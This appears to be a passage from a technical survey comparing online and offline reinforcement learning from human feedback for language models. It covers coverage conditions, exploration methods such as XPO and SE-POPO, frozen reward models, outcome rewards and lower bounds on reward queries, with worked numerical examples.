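A uniform condition can still be too weak to make online learning easy. Some offline theorems assume only that errors in the value functions are at most C times larger under any policy than under the data. Xie and colleagues show that online learning can be hard even when a data distribution satisfying this condition exists, each state has only two actions, and the class is complete. In their construction, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with C and with the number of steps, up to the number of states. The construction relies on averaging the errors over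 all the steps, and they leave open whether it would still work under a condition that applies to each step separately.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

GOLF has to search a set of value functions for the most optimistic one, which is impractical for a language model. Xie and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2024, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). It modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the optimal penalised policy in reverse. If π_r is the optimal policy for a reward r, then

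β·log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − V_r(x),

where V_r(x) = β·log Z(x) is the best penalised value that any policy could reach on prompt x if r were the true reward. V_r(x) cancels when we subtract one response from another, so a policy's log-probabilities contain a complete set of reward differences, and DPO fits them to the labels.

In each round XPO draws one response from the current policy and a second response, ỹ, from the base model. A person or a model labels the pair. XPO then chooses the policy that minimises the DPO loss on all pairs so far plus

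α·Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i),

where α is a small positive number. The extra term rewards policies that give the base model's past responses a lower probability. To see why this is a form of optimism, average the formula above over the base model's responses. The left side is lower when V_r(x) is further above the base model's average reward. The term therefore favours reward functions under which the best policy would beat the base model by the widest margin.

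The guarantee has two assumptions. The policy class Π must contain the optimal penalised policy, and |log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]| must be at most V_max/β for every policy in the class. With high probability, the best policy from T rounds then falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov(Π)·log|Π|/T),

leaving out further logarithmic factors. The base model's coverage appears only through V_max, which limits the logarithm of the ratio. A response that the base model gives with probability 1/10,000 adds about 9 to that logarithm, where an ordinary coverage coefficient would be 10,000. The optimal policy can thus be one that the base model hardly ever follows. If the base model gives a response probability zero, though, the assumption fails for any policy that uses it.

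By contrast, the paper includes a problem where online DPO without the extra term can fail even though there are only two responses and coverability is therefore at most 2. The base model hardly ever produces the better response, so with constant probability this version of online DPO stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

XPO's guarantee is limited by its dependence on the coverability of whole responses, which can be as large as the number of possible token sequences if the policy class is unrestricted. Coverability is smaller when the policies in the class resemble one another, but the theorem does not include an estimate for a real language model. XPO's loss is also hard to minimise exactly, and how much computation this takes remains unresolved.

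### The exponential cost of lopsided comparisons

The number of labels scales with the square of the factor e^(2R_max), which is e^(4R_max). That is about 55 when the reward range is 1 and about 485 million when it is 5. Like the factor 1/γ in the offline bound, it arises because labels comparing responses with very different rewards carry little information. Xie and colleagues considered this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

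Preference labels also mean that trying a response may not reduce the uncertainty about it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses an optimistic method that draws both responses from the current policy. In an example with one good response and two bad ones, the method can select the two bad responses because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain. It then compares them with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, it stays at least 1/2 short of the optimum for a number of rounds exponential in R_max/β.

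Drawing the second response from the base model, as XPO does, avoids this problem but can cause another. In Li and Yan's second example, the base model nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and two other responses have rewards R_max and R_max − 2. At R_max = 10, these two beat the usual response 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell which is better. The example is consistent with the exponential factor in XPO's guarantee and shows that a tighter analysis alone could not remove that factor for this way of sampling.

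*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential dependence on R_max by changing the opponent, the policy that supplies the second response in each comparison. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R_max stages. The opponent stays fixed within a stage, and the bonus favours policies that might beat it often. Each stage's resulting policy becomes the next stage's opponent. Even against a weak opponent, each stage can find a policy whose reward is higher by a constant amount, so after about R_max stages the opponent is strong enough for the comparisons to be close. Once a response's reward is at most 1 higher than its opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability, a factor that is linear in R_max rather than exponential.

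The number of labels is then of order d·R_max⁷·log|R|/ε², where R is the class of candidate rewards. At a reward range of 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, compared with 485 million for e^(4R_max), although both figures leave out constant factors. The main theorem requires a very weak KL penalty and assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features. An appendix extends the theorem to more general classes.

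Li and Yan also reach a polynomial bound, but by comparing each policy with the one from the previous round. Their regret bound is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small. The proof covers a short list of responses to a single prompt, a setting that resembles language models less than the one for SE-POPO does.

In practice the differences have been small so far. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each method. On held-out prompts, judged by the preference model that labelled the training data, the win rates were 72.4% for online DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with a different judge and a correction for length, they were 36.1%, 38.2% and 40.1%. The order agrees with the theory, but exponential factors would not be expected to show in three rounds from a capable starting model.

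None of this applies to a learner that receives the reward itself. It can easily tell a score of 10 from a score of 8, regardless of what the base model would have answered.

### When the KL penalty does the exploring

A learner can also do without optimism if the KL penalty is strong. Wang and colleagues study a greedy learner that fits a reward function to its past scores and then samples from the optimal penalised policy for that estimate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and N candidate reward functions, its regret under the penalised objective is at most of order

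(1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(NT/δ).

This grows only with powers of log T, much more slowly than √T, and does not involve a dataset or the eluder dimension. The factor e^(2/β) is still a kind of coverage coefficient, because the penalty keeps all the policies that a greedy learner might use close together, as in the offline case. Each past policy covers each future one with a ratio of at most e^(2/β), so the learner's own data always cover its next choice. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has a similar online result for preference labels, but its bound has a factor of e^(1/β) and still includes the eluder dimension.

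At β = 1 the factor e^(2/β) is about 7, and at β = 0.1 it is about 485 million. Accordingly, Wang and colleagues find that the greedy bound is better when the penalty is strong and the optimistic bound is better when it is weak. In the two-response example where online DPO fails, the number of wasted rounds also grows exponentially as β shrinks, which suggests that the exponential dependence on 1/β is real for passive exploration.

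### One score for the whole response

GOLF receives a reward after every step, whereas a proof checker or a test suite usually gives one score at the end. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that this makes surprisingly little difference when coverability is small. With outcome rewards only, their optimistic algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

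C_cov·d·H³/ε²

episodes, where d measures the size of the function classes on a logarithmic scale. GOLF's bound has H² in the same place, so the missing intermediate scores cost at most one more factor of H in the guarantee.

The learner now has to work out how much each step contributed. It chooses a value function and a model of the stepwise rewards together. The pair should predict a high total reward and have small Bellman errors, and the modeled rewards should add up to the observed final scores. To collect data, the learner follows its new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for each h from 1 to H. These runs provide evidence about individual steps and account for the additional factor of H.

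Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward model first and then applying optimism to the value function, though simpler, can fail no matter how many episodes the learner runs. This is because a wrong reward model can keep leading the learner to places where the error does not show in the final scores.

The theorem assumes completeness and that both the value functions and the stepwise rewards are realizable. If the classes contain the truth only up to an error ε_app, the bound on the shortfall increases by about C_cov·H²·ε_app, so even a small modelling error can add a lot to the bound when there are many steps.

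Language models allow a simpler version, because the chosen token fully determines the next state. The reward for a step is exactly the value before the step minus the value after it. Summing these differences over a response predicts its final score from the value function alone, so the learner needs neither a separate reward model nor the completeness assumption. The bound for this version is of order C′_cov·H⁴/ε², again times the size of the function class, where C′_cov is the per-prompt coverability averaged over prompts.

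## Which assumptions account for the difference

Unlike an online learner with an exact verifier, an offline learner with preference labels has to use responses that someone else collected, has noisy labels, and can't get labels for new responses. We can find which of these differences creates the need for data coverage by changing them one at a time in the example with 1,000 responses, where one response is correct and the base model gives it probability 1/10,000.

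| Who chooses the responses | Source of the labels | Result in the example | Data coverage needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, in advance | People's preferences | 100 logged pairs barely change the odds | Yes |
| Base model, in advance | Exact scores | The log misses the correct response 98% of the time, leaving a guess among at least 800 | Yes |
| Learner | Reward model trained on the log, then frozen | The same guess, however many responses the learner submits | Yes |
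| Learner | New comparisons by people | 150,000 labels identify the correct response about 99% of the time | No |
| Learner | Exact verifier | About 500 queries on average, 1,000 at most | No |

### One example, five sources of feedback

With preference labels, the log of 200 samples becomes 100 pairs. Usually none of them contains the correct response, so every label is a random choice between two wrong responses. Even when the correct response appears, one label is weak evidence. A response that wins its only comparison becomes about 1.46 times as likely to be correct, which raises the learner's estimate from 0.1% to 0.15%. The learner would need roughly 60 comparisons that include the correct response to reach even odds.

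With exact scores, the correct response needs to appear in the log only once instead of 60 times, so the log can be about 60 times shorter. But the response still appears only once in 10,000 samples, so the log's length remains proportional to the data-coverage coefficient.

Training against a frozen reward model is the least obvious case because it looks online. Developers train a reward model on logged preferences, stop updating it, and use it to score new responses from the language model. The learner chooses its responses, but the scores depend only on the log. Since the responses in the example share no features, the log gives the reward model no basis for ranking the 800 or more that are missing from it. Training the reward model, sampling responses and scoring them amount to one randomized algorithm whose only information about rewards comes from the log, so the earlier argument about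 two reward functions that fit the same log applies to the whole procedure.

A learner that can request new comparisons can compare every candidate with the same opponent, a response that is almost certainly wrong. The correct response then wins about 73% of the time and the others about half the time. After 150 comparisons per candidate, the correct response has the most wins in about 99% of runs, and a learner that drops candidates that fall behind early needs fewer comparisons. The number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on how often the base model would have produced the correct response.

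To do without data coverage, the learner must both choose the responses and get new, unbiased feedback on them. A log of exact scores doesn't remove the need for coverage, but new comparisons from people do, even though they are much noisier, so label accuracy doesn't explain the difference. A learner that chooses its responses but scores them with a frozen reward model still needs coverage.

The learner also has to make use of its ability to choose which responses to sample. Xie and colleagues point out that drawing new samples from the current policy is not the same as deliberately exploring. Such passive exploration removes the dependence on a dataset but can make the learner depend on the base model instead, as online DPO's failure on their two-response problem shows.

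### A weaker coverage condition for frozen reward models

Training against a frozen reward model needs less coverage than DPO. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that, when the logged data come from the base model, DPO can converge to the optimal policy only if the base model covers every policy. Reinforcement learning on a frozen reward model needs the base model to cover only the policies within a limited KL divergence of it, because the KL penalty keeps the learned policy within that range.

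In the example, limiting the divergence to about 0.04 reduces the largest ratio from 10,000 to about 100. But Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence, so the weaker condition can still be hard to satisfy.

The new samples help because the learner can use them, without labels, to measure how far its policy has moved from the base model. DPO alone can produce a policy whose KL divergence from the base model is infinite. Song and colleagues therefore proposed HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the logged pairs and uses unlabelled new samples to control the divergence. HyPO outperformed DPO on a summarisation task and on general chat benchmarks.

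### When a log informs responses it lacks

The thousand responses share no features, which is the worst case for learning from a log. Suppose instead that they are the codes from 000 to 999 and the reward is the number of digits in the right place, so that it is a sum of three terms, one for each digit. A log of 200 codes with their exact rewards contains each digit in each position about 20 times. That is enough to work out the correct code even if it isn't in the log, and a reward model with the same additive form fitted to this log would score every code correctly.

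The coverage condition now applies to digits instead of whole codes. If the base model never starts a code with 7, a learner that assumes only additivity can't determine the value of a 7 in that position from the logged scores. An online learner can score 000 and then change one digit at a time, which determines every reward in 28 queries. For noisy scores and d features, Foster and colleagues give a bound of order d²/ε² on the number of reward queries XPO needs, whatever the base model's coverage.

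Shared structure may also explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable when both are mediocre, because a model that generalises across responses can move the probability to a better one that is missing from the dataset. Without that ability to generalise, DPO can raise the probability of worse responses instead.

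In tasks with many steps, linear structure can help an offline learner much less. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) shows that an offline learner can need exponentially many samples when the value function is linear in the features, even if it observes rewards and transitions exactly and its data come from the best distribution that could be chosen in advance. Online learning can be exponentially easier in these problems. Neither label noise nor a wrong model class can account for that gap, so the remaining explanation is that the online learner can choose actions based on earlier results. If a whole response counts as one action, however, the value is just the reward, and covering the feature directions is enough, as with the codes.

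### Why new samples help without new labels

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) presents an information-theoretic case against frozen reward models. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that processing a dataset cannot add to the information it contains about anything else. A reward model is computed from the preference data, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. With enough computing power, a learner could calculate the optimal policy for the reward model without drawing any samples.

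Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two-stage method and DPO give the same policy under idealised conditions. A policy's log-probabilities contain a complete set of reward differences. If the reward models are exactly those that policies in the class can represent, fitting a reward and then finding its optimal policy is equivalent to fitting the policy directly. The result holds for a dataset of any size and coverage, but it assumes exact optimisation and a policy class that contains the solution. Song and colleagues find a difference partly because they allow reward modelling to differ between the two methods.

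In practice the two-stage method usually performs better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to write summaries, using the same preference data, starting model and DPO loss for both methods. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

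A difference in regularisation couldn't explain the result, because both versions used the same KL penalty. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts hardly changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply made the optimisation easier. It also seems unlikely that online training helped only because reward models are better at learning from varied data, since it still improved a DPO policy when all the preference data came from a single model.

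Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If training tends to find simple reward functions, and these take less data to learn, then the second stage only has to search among policies that are optimal for a simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. If so, the advantage of online training should vanish when judging is as complex as writing, and they tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, online training improved the win rate by only about 1%. They also tried ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, in order. A model that has learned the references well enough to judge by this score could also write them out. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

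*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a similar mathematical case in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n samples, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward learner restricted to sparse solutions can reach about k·log(d)/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the second figure is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute that the difficulty of writing is the cause. A policy trained with DPO can serve as a reward model that scores each response by β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. They prove that such a policy can score every correct response above every wrong one by a margin δ while its probability of answering correctly is at most exp(δ/β) times the base model's. In the example, with β = δ = 1, the policy could rank all 1,000 responses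 properly and still produce the correct one only about 0.03% of the time.

Their experiment supports the proof. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The trained policy was 99.3% accurate on test pairs when used as a reward model, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it generated no valid cycles.

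Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of policies used as reward models to their dependence on specific wording. Raising a policy's probability of one response may not raise its probability of a paraphrase with different tokens, whereas a separate reward model scores an internal representation that can be similar for both. In their tests, these policies performed worse than separate reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

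The two tests by Swamy and colleagues don't clearly distinguish between these explanations. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so sensitivity to wording does no harm in that test, and two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase. The experiments show that a frozen reward model can help a learner make better use of a log. But under either explanation, the frozen model doesn't resolve anything about the reward that the log leaves undetermined.

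The data-processing argument doesn't apply to an exact verifier because its verdicts add new information. Identifying one response among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which the verdicts eventually supply. Swamy and colleagues suggest that their argument extends to verifiable tasks, but the case they spell out uses a reward model trained on a verifier's labels, and such a model is again a processed form of a dataset.

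### What exactness adds

People's comparisons are enough to remove the data-coverage condition, so the reward does not have to be exact for that purpose. One benefit of an exact reward is that the learner needs fewer queries. In the example, it needs one query for each candidate instead of about 150 comparisons. A learner with a noisy reward oracle has to query repeatedly, or combine scores from related responses, to average out the errors.

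An exact reward also has no systematic errors for optimisation to exploit. Suppose that a reward model's scores are close to 1 for the correct response and 0 for the others, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.3. The scores would look fairly accurate on a random response, but the highest score among the 999 wrong responses would be about 0.97 on average, nearly the same as the correct response's. The highest error grows as the search widens, from about 0.46 on average among 10 responses to 1.46 among a million. Querying a frozen reward model again doesn't help, because it returns the same score. Verifiers with repeatable errors have a similar problem.

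People's judgements can also be biased, and new comparisons then lead the learner confidently to the wrong response. Swamy and colleagues consider the Bradley–Terry model unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters. Raters with different views can together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can represent such circular preferences. The guarantees for preference labels therefore depend on an assumption about people that is unnecessary with an exact verifier.

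### What the online guarantees still assume

The guarantees assume that the learner can make as many queries as the bound requires. Online feedback helps a great deal even when the learner makes only 200 queries, the same as the number of entries in the log. It then finds the correct response 20% of the time, while the log contains it 2% of the time. To be nearly certain of finding it, the learner needs almost 1,000 queries.

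Text generation also has known, deterministic transitions, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result. This assumption does not account for the difference, because GOLF's guarantee holds without data coverage even when transitions are random. It does matter for the simpler methods. According to Xie and colleagues, XPO's analysis allows unknown transitions if they are deterministic, but the DPO loss is unsuitable for random ones because the formula linking log-probabilities to rewards then fails for individual sequences. A language model that browses websites or talks to users may face random transitions.

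Both kinds of guarantee usually assume realizability, but an exact verifier can reveal when that assumption fails. If the learner's class omits the correct response, the learner will try the other 999 and the verifier will reject them all. A log with no accepted response doesn't show whether the class is wrong or the log just happened to miss the correct response. A frozen reward model can also carry the mistake into all later training. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that when the reward class omits the true reward, the two-stage method can end with a suboptimal policy where DPO would still find the best one.

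Finally, the learner chooses its responses but not its prompts, so online learning still needs a data-coverage condition on the prompts. Foster and colleagues assume that training prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution used to evaluate the final policy's reward. If one kind of question makes up 1% of use but 0.01% of training prompts, the policy's errors on it count 100 times as much in use as in training. Feedback on responses to other questions will not correct those errors unless the policy generalises from those questions to this one.

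### Knowing that a response is good enough

When an exact reward has a known maximum, the learner can also tell that a response is optimal without trying the alternatives. If a proof checker accepts a proof, for example, no response to that prompt can score higher, so the learner can stop searching. This also works offline, where a single logged response with the maximum reward of 1 is enough. However, the reward shows only that this response is optimal for its prompt, and doesn't show how the policy will do on other prompts.

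If the maximum reward is unknown, the learner can't tell from a response's exact score whether the response is nearly the best. Timing a program may give its running time precisely, but a faster program might exist. To be sure, the learner has to rule out responses that score much higher.

*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) calls learning verifiable if the algorithm can stop and guarantee, with high probability, that its policy is within ε of the best. Unverifiable learning may produce an equally good policy but can't give that guarantee. The paper observes that work on online learning typically aims for the verifiable kind, while recent offline theory, especially on pessimism, mostly concerns the unverifiable kind. The two sets of theorems are therefore less directly comparable than they look.

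Their example has A actions. The best has an average reward of 1, the others 1 − 3ε, and the log contains many samples of the best action and none of the rest. A pessimistic learner picks the best action immediately. To certify that choice, any algorithm must try each of the other A − 1 actions on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² times, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With A = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.2 million tries, ignoring constants. With exact scores, one try per action would be enough, but confirming the choice would still take 999 queries. The lower bound assumes that another action might have a reward above 1, so a learner that knew that 1 was the maximum could stop at once.

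A log can be enough for certification if it covers the alternatives, though it need not cover them all equally well. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove this for problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In the simplest case, the number of samples an action needs is proportional to 1/max(gap, ε)², where the gap is how far the action falls short of the best one. At ε = 0.05, an action with a gap of 0.5 needs only a hundredth as many samples as a nearly optimal one. This coverage requirement is still stronger than single-policy coverage.

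A learner can use new queries to collect data missing from the log. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano construct a pair of problems in which the log has enough data to settle a difficult choice in one situation but omits two of the three actions in another, where the choice is easy. A learner with only the log is suboptimal by at least order √ε in one of the two problems, and a learner without the log needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes. Their algorithm uses both sources and needs at most on the order of 1/ε^1.6. At ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, this is about 1,600 episodes instead of 10,000.

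## How many reward queries exploration still needs

The guarantees for online learning replace data coverage with another quantity, such as coverability, the number of features or the eluder dimension. Some such quantity is unavoidable because, on some problems, every algorithm needs an enormous number of reward queries even when the reward is exact.

### One correct response among K

Suppose exactly one of K responses has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and the learner has no idea which one is correct. Every score is 0 until the learner submits the correct response, so even an adaptive algorithm could choose its queries up to that point in advance. The first q queries on that list include the correct response with probability q/K. If the learner can also guess after q failures, its chance of being right is (q + 1)/K, so it needs at least K/2 − 1 queries to be right half the time.

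Ten yes-or-no questions would identify one response among 1,000 if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. A reward oracle scores one response at a time, so a reward of 0 rules out only that response.

With a vocabulary of k tokens, there are K = k^N responses of N tokens. For k = 10, that is 1,000 responses when N = 3 and 10^20 when N = 20. A checker that ran a million tests a second would take about 1.6 million years to test half of the 20-token responses. Foster and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot find a near-optimal policy without enumerating the response space.

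A single correct response is an extreme case. If M of the K responses are correct, a random search finds the first after (K + 1)/(M + 1) queries on average, or 91 when 10 responses in 1,000 are correct. But these counts are for one prompt, and a learner with 1,000 unrelated prompts has to repeat the search 1,000 times unless it can generalise between them.

Exploration takes more queries when the reward is noisy. Suppose that a wrong response scores 1 with probability 1/2, and the correct response scores 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. The average of n scores is typically off by about 1/(2√n), so the learner has to try each response on the order of 1/ε² times to detect the difference. With K possible responses, the total is of order K/ε², a standard lower bound for such noisy problems that Chen and colleagues use in their work on outcome rewards. An exact reward removes the factor 1/ε², but the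 number of queries still grows in proportion to K. For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, noisy scores require about 100,000 queries, ignoring constants, while exact scores require 500 on average.

### Combination locks

A combination lock spreads the same difficulty over H steps. Each step has k options, only one of them right. A single wrong step makes the reward 0, so getting 19 steps out of 20 right earns no more than getting none right. If the learner sees only the final score, this is the previous problem with K = k^H.

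Long responses are therefore hard even for a policy that is usually right at each step. If a policy independently picks the right option 90% of the time at each step, it opens a 20-step lock in 12% of attempts but a 200-step lock only about once in 1.4 billion attempts.

The lock becomes easy to open if it visibly jams at the first wrong digit, because the learner can then see where it went wrong and work out the digits one at a time. Each digit takes at most nine failures, because the tenth option must be right if the other nine are wrong. A 20-digit lock therefore opens after at most 181 attempts, although the reward is 0 until the last one.

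Coverability captures this difference. In the lock that jams, the learner is either on track or jammed at each step and has 10 actions, so coverability is at most 20, however long the lock is. If the learner sees only the digits it has entered, as a language model sees only its own text, every sequence is a separate state and coverability can be 10^20. Seeing the jams lets a deliberate explorer open the lock in at most 181 attempts, but a passive learner that keeps picking digits at random still has only a 1 in 10^20 chance per attempt.

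A proof assistant that reports the first invalid line gives the learner only some of this information, because a step can be logically valid without helping to complete the proof.

### What structure buys

If responses share features, the number of queries can depend on the number of features d instead of K. If the reward is linear, r\*(x,y) = θ\*·φ(x,y), each exact score gives one equation for the d unknown weights. The learner can submit d responses with linearly independent features, solve for θ\*, and calculate the reward of every other response without further queries. Scoring the 20-digit code by its number of correct digits, as in the earlier three-digit example, reduces the number of queries from as many as 10^20 to 181.

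With noisy scores, the bound for XPO mentioned earlier is of order d²/ε². At d = 100 and ε = 0.1 that is about a million queries, whereas K/ε² for 10^20 unrelated responses is 10^22. (Finding the best response under known weights may still take a lot of computation, which reward queries don't measure.)

The reduction in queries depends on the reward scoring better wrong responses above worse ones. A code with 12 correct digits scores higher than one with 11, so the learner can use the scores to move toward the full code. Suppose the checker instead returns 1 for the full code and 0 for everything else. This checker is also exact and ranks the same code best, but the learner must again search for one 20-digit code among 10^20.

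### When the learner sees only the total

A reward can also have helpful structure at each step that the total reward lacks. When coverability is small, the guarantee with outcome rewards is worse than the guarantee with per-step rewards by only a factor of H. But Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems in which the difference is exponential in d. With per-step rewards, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. With only outcome rewards, every algorithm needs at least on the order of e^(cd) episodes to reliably find a policy within 0.1 of the best, where c is a positive constant.

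In the construction, the learner chooses among N actions, each of which is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The inner product of any two different vectors is at most 2/3. One of the vectors, v, is the hidden target. If the learner picks a in the first step, it earns

r₁ = (1/3)·[1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − 2/3)].

In the second step it earns the following, whatever it does there:

r₂ = (1/3)·[1 − a·v].

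Each reward is a simple function of one weighted sum, a·v, which makes it "generalized linear". Algorithms that exploit this structure can learn such rewards easily when they see them separately. But the linear parts have opposite signs, so the total is

r₁ + r₂ = (1/3)·[2 + max(0, a·v − 2/3)].

The total is 2/3 for every wrong action and 7/9 for the target. A learner that sees only totals must therefore search for one action among N, and N can be exponential in d. The construction has about 1.5^(d/2) vectors, which is 638 million at d = 100.

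In Chen and colleagues' version, the outcome is a noisy yes-or-no signal whose average is this total. An exact total would remove the noise, but the learner would still have to search, because every wrong action would return exactly 2/3. By contrast, a learner with exact per-step scores could calculate a·v = 1 − 3r₂ for each action a it tried, and would know v after trying d linearly independent actions.

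The result is consistent with the earlier guarantee for outcome rewards, because each of the N actions is the best one in some problem, so coverability is N. The learner loses the alternative of exploiting the structure of the rewards. The transitions are known and deterministic, as in text generation, so randomness doesn't cause the difficulty. The construction needs two rewards that cancel almost perfectly, and there is no particular reason to expect this in mathematics or programming tasks. But a pass-or-fail verifier has a similar effect without cancellation, because it gives 0 to both a nearly correct proof and nonsense.

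Chen and colleagues also give a small example of a failure described earlier, in which a learner that starts by fitting its reward model gets stuck. The first step has only one possible reward, and the second offers a choice between A and B.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 with A | Step 2 with B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong reward model | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

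If the learner adopts the wrong model, it picks B and receives 0.39, exactly as the model predicts, so it never discovers the error, even with exact scores. A learner that is optimistic over both models tries A once because it might earn 0.40, and can then reject the wrong model. The loss is only 0.01 per episode, but more queries won't remove it unless the learner has a reason to try A.

### The price of passive exploration

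Online DPO, a passive method, has no such reason built in. The two-response example from Xie and colleagues, in which online DPO can fail for exponentially many rounds, leads to a lower bound that Foster and colleagues state in terms of reward queries. Up to constants, online DPO needs at least

min{C_cov(π\*_β), exp(R_max/β)}

queries in the worst case, where C_cov(π\*_β) is base-model coverage. This holds even with few features and a fixed target accuracy. It also applies when online DPO receives numerical scores, so noisy preference labels are not the cause.

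As the background section showed, base-model coverage never exceeds exp(R_max/β), so the first term is never larger than the second. The second term shows how large the number of reward queries can become for a given penalty.

Suppose the base model gives the better of two responses with probability 1/10,000. Nearly every pair that online DPO draws is then the worse response twice, which carries no information. After 5,000 rounds, there is a 37% chance that the better response has never appeared. If the scores were exact, a learner that deliberately tried both responses would need two queries.

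Deliberate exploration compares less well with sampling from the base model when the problem has no structure. In the example with 1,000 responses, enumeration needed fewer reward queries than sampling. But if there were 10^20 responses and the base model still gave the correct one probability 1/10,000, sampling would need far fewer. Deliberate exploration has an advantage when structure makes the number of informative queries small, or when the base model is worse than a uniform guess.

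### Why greedy sampling can still be efficient

Some results on the KL penalty seem to contradict the lower bound for online DPO. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that the regret of a greedy learner with no exploration bonus grows only as log T. In each round, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the base model. For Bradley–Terry preferences, if the reward and policy classes match, this algorithm is XPO with the bonus set to zero.

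In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) reach the same growth rate with an optimistic algorithm that receives noisy numerical scores. Most earlier analyses of online learning with a KL penalty either gave √T, the usual rate without a penalty, or relied on strong coverage assumptions.

Both proofs rely on the penalty to reduce the loss from small estimation errors. Without a penalty, a learner whose estimates are off by e can pick the wrong response and lose about e. With a penalty, the optimal policy changes smoothly as the estimates change, and the loss is at most about e²/β. If the error after n tries is about 1/√n, the loss is about 1/(βn). Over T tries, these losses add up to about (1/β)·log T, whereas the losses of 1/√n without a penalty add up to about 2√T.

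The two bounds differ in another factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, N candidate functions and eluder dimension d_E, they are of order

(1/β)·d_E·log(NT) for the optimistic algorithm, and

e^(1/β)·d_E·log(NT/δ) for greedy sampling.

The exponential factor is the cap on how far a candidate optimal policy can depart from the base model. It enters the greedy proof in the step that converts errors on the base model's responses into errors on other policies' responses. Zhao and colleagues don't need this step, because optimism bounds the loss by the uncertainty under the policy that already supplies the new data.

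The table shows how these factors change with β. The last column gives how many rounds online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the optimum in the two-response example. That result applies only when β is below about 0.087.

| β | Factor in the optimistic bound | Factor in the greedy bound | Rounds in which online DPO can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | – |
| 0.05 | 20 | 485 million | 6 |
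| 0.02 | 50 | 5 × 10^21 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3 × 10^43 | 134,000 |

The large constant is enough to reconcile the results. A regret bound is informative only once T exceeds it, because until then it allows a substantial loss in every round. At β = 0.01, the greedy bound is uninformative for more than 10^43 rounds, so a failure lasting 134,000 rounds doesn't violate it. The bound grows logarithmically in T for a fixed penalty, but greedy sampling is provably efficient in practice only if the penalty is fairly strong.

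How strong a penalty a learner can accept depends on the base model. If the base model gives the only correct response probability p, the optimal penalised policy gives it with probability 1/2 when

e^(1/β) = (1 − p)/p.

If each draw has probability p = 1/10,000 of finding the correct response, the optimal policy is right half the time when β is about 0.11. The factor in the greedy bound is then 9,999, almost the same as the average number of draws needed to find the response by chance. For the optimal policy to be right 99% of the time, the factor has to be about 990,000. A stronger penalty (a larger β) makes both the bound and the benefit of learning much smaller.

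At β = 0.11, the factor 1/β in the optimistic bound is only about 9. But an optimistic learner still has to search among K unrelated responses, because the eluder dimension is then at least about K. Any untried response could be the correct one, so each can have a reward the learner didn't predict the first time it is tried. With optimism, the number of reward queries depends on the structure of the problem instead of on the base model.

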